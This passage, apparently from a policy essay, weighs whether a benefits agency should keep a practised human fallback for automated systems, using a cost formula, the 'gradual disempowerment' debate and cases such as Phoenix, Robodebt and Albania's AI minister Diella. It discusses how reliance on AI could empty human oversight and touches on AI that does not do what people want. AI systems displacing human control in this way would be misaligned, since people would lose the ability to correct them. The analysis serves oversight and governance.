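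Some reasons for stopping a system also remain however well it performs. A very capable system can follow a mistaken specification perfectly, and its supplier can still double the price. Suppose improvements cut the yearly chance of a serious fault from 2% to 0.5%, so that *q* falls from 4.5% to 3%. Meanwhile, the agency relies on the system for more work, so *L*<sub>0</sub> rises to €50 million. *L*<sub>1</sub> rises to €10 million because manual work now falls further short of what the system does. The capacity then saves an expected €1.2 million a year, slightly more than before. If the cost of keeping people in practice had also risen to €1.3 million, the agency would no longer break even. Improvement therefore does not settle whether the capacity is worth its cost.

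### Can dependence empty formal authority?

The calculation treats each agency separately, but Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, consider what might happen if AI replaced human work across the economy, culture and government. They argue that all three serve people partly because voters and consumers steer them, and partly because they cannot function without human labour. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so it has a reason to look after them. If AI supplied the revenue and did the work, that reason would weaken, much as oil income can make a government less responsive to its citizens.

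Elections and oversight boards might survive this change but lose much of their effect. Politicians would still make decisions, but they might depend on AI for advice on what to enact, how to draft it and what existing law means. Officials might be unable to review the results without more AI. Kulveit and colleagues also describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people stop developing skills that they expect machines to take over. This could harm a benefits agency early, because few recruits will spend years learning casework if they expect the job to disappear.

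Front-line discretion is one of the human checks that automation can remove. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) explains that officials used to shape welfare policy by judging individual cases, and that encoding a rule moves this discretion to the system's designers. A caseworker who can no longer depart from a rule cannot refuse to apply it when it is plainly unjust.

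The argument of *Gradual Disempowerment* is conceptual, and critics dispute several of its steps. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes its author calls "very rough", argues that the most convincing versions of the argument either assume AI that does not do what people want or end with a few people holding most of the power. It adds that people could respond to a gradual problem as it emerged, perhaps with AI's help, and that refusing to hand decisions to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake because humans are often selfish and incompetent.

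Much of this disagreement depends on whether people could still respond by the time they noticed the problem. Canada noticed the faults in its Phoenix payroll system quickly but had no working alternative to return to. A gradual process gives people more time to notice a problem, but that helps only if they keep the means to respond.

Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that disempowerment scenarios include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as protest and political conflict. Such resistance does occur in public administration, but how quickly it works varies. Protest ended England's computed grades within days, whereas opponents of Robodebt needed years.

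*preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions the starting assumption that institutions serve people reasonably well today. Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits affair support that doubt, since human officials were in charge in both. Keeping people in an organisation therefore does not guarantee that it will treat claimants well.

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) deals more directly with the loss of institutional capacity. It describes how repeated crises draw experts away from long-term work until rebuilding their expertise becomes impractical. In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity becomes irrecoverable in 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with standard safeguards. These figures follow from the model's equations and should not guide planning. Sahoo's proposal to protect prevention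 budgets from the demands of each new crisis is more practical, and it resembles the protected budget line that a fallback needs.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish delegation from disempowerment. People who delegate a great deal may keep effective decision rights, other options and institutions that can revise the arrangement. In their account, disempowerment becomes permanent only when there is no longer a realistic way to restore human influence. By that standard, an agency that automates nearly all its decisions can remain in control if it can still take the work back.

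Titles are a poor guide to who has that control. The *gradual disempowerment monthly roundup*, in which one of the paper's co-authors collects possible warning signs, includes Albania's appointment of an AI system called Diella as a government minister. The government and Microsoft built Diella on OpenAI's models, initially as a chatbot to help citizens with online services. The appointment matters less than whether Albanian officials can overrule Diella and do the same work without it.

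Phoenix already supports the claim that officials can keep legal authority over a system they cannot stop. That claim is a reason for a benefits agency to give the capacity some weight even where the formula's result is close to break-even. The agency can accept it without deciding whether humanity as a whole faces disempowerment.

### Choosing where to keep the full capacity

No large organisation can afford a full fallback for every automated system. The VA's inventory lists 367 AI systems (Oliverio, 2026, *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems*). Keeping the full capacity for all of them at €1 million each would cost €367 million a year, much of it for tools that staff could switch off without claimants noticing.

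An agency can begin by asking what happens to people when a system is wrong or stops. The full capacity is most valuable where a mistake can take away someone's income, home or liberty, and where the service ends if nobody makes a decision. It is less valuable where payments continue by default or another office can do the work. The agency should then ask whether the people affected could notice an error themselves, and strengthen independent checks if they could not. Finally, it should consider how long lost skills would take to rebuild, because a task that a new recruit can learn in a week does not need a standing team.

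The fictional agency might sort its own systems as follows.

| Function | What happens if it is wrong or stops | What the agency should keep |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding claims | Households may lose their income | Regular sample checks, a practised fallback team and a tested exit plan |
| Choosing claims for fraud investigation | The wrong people face investigation, but payments can continue if it stops | Random checks of claims it did not select, and authority to suspend it |
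| Answering claimants' questions online | Claimants may miss a deadline or a payment | Sample checks of answers, and a staffed telephone line |
| Summarising internal meetings | Staff lose some time | The ability to switch it off and export the records |

The agency should sort its automated systems again whenever their use changes. If staff let the fraud tool suspend payments during an investigation, the tool can leave a household without income, so it belongs in the first row.
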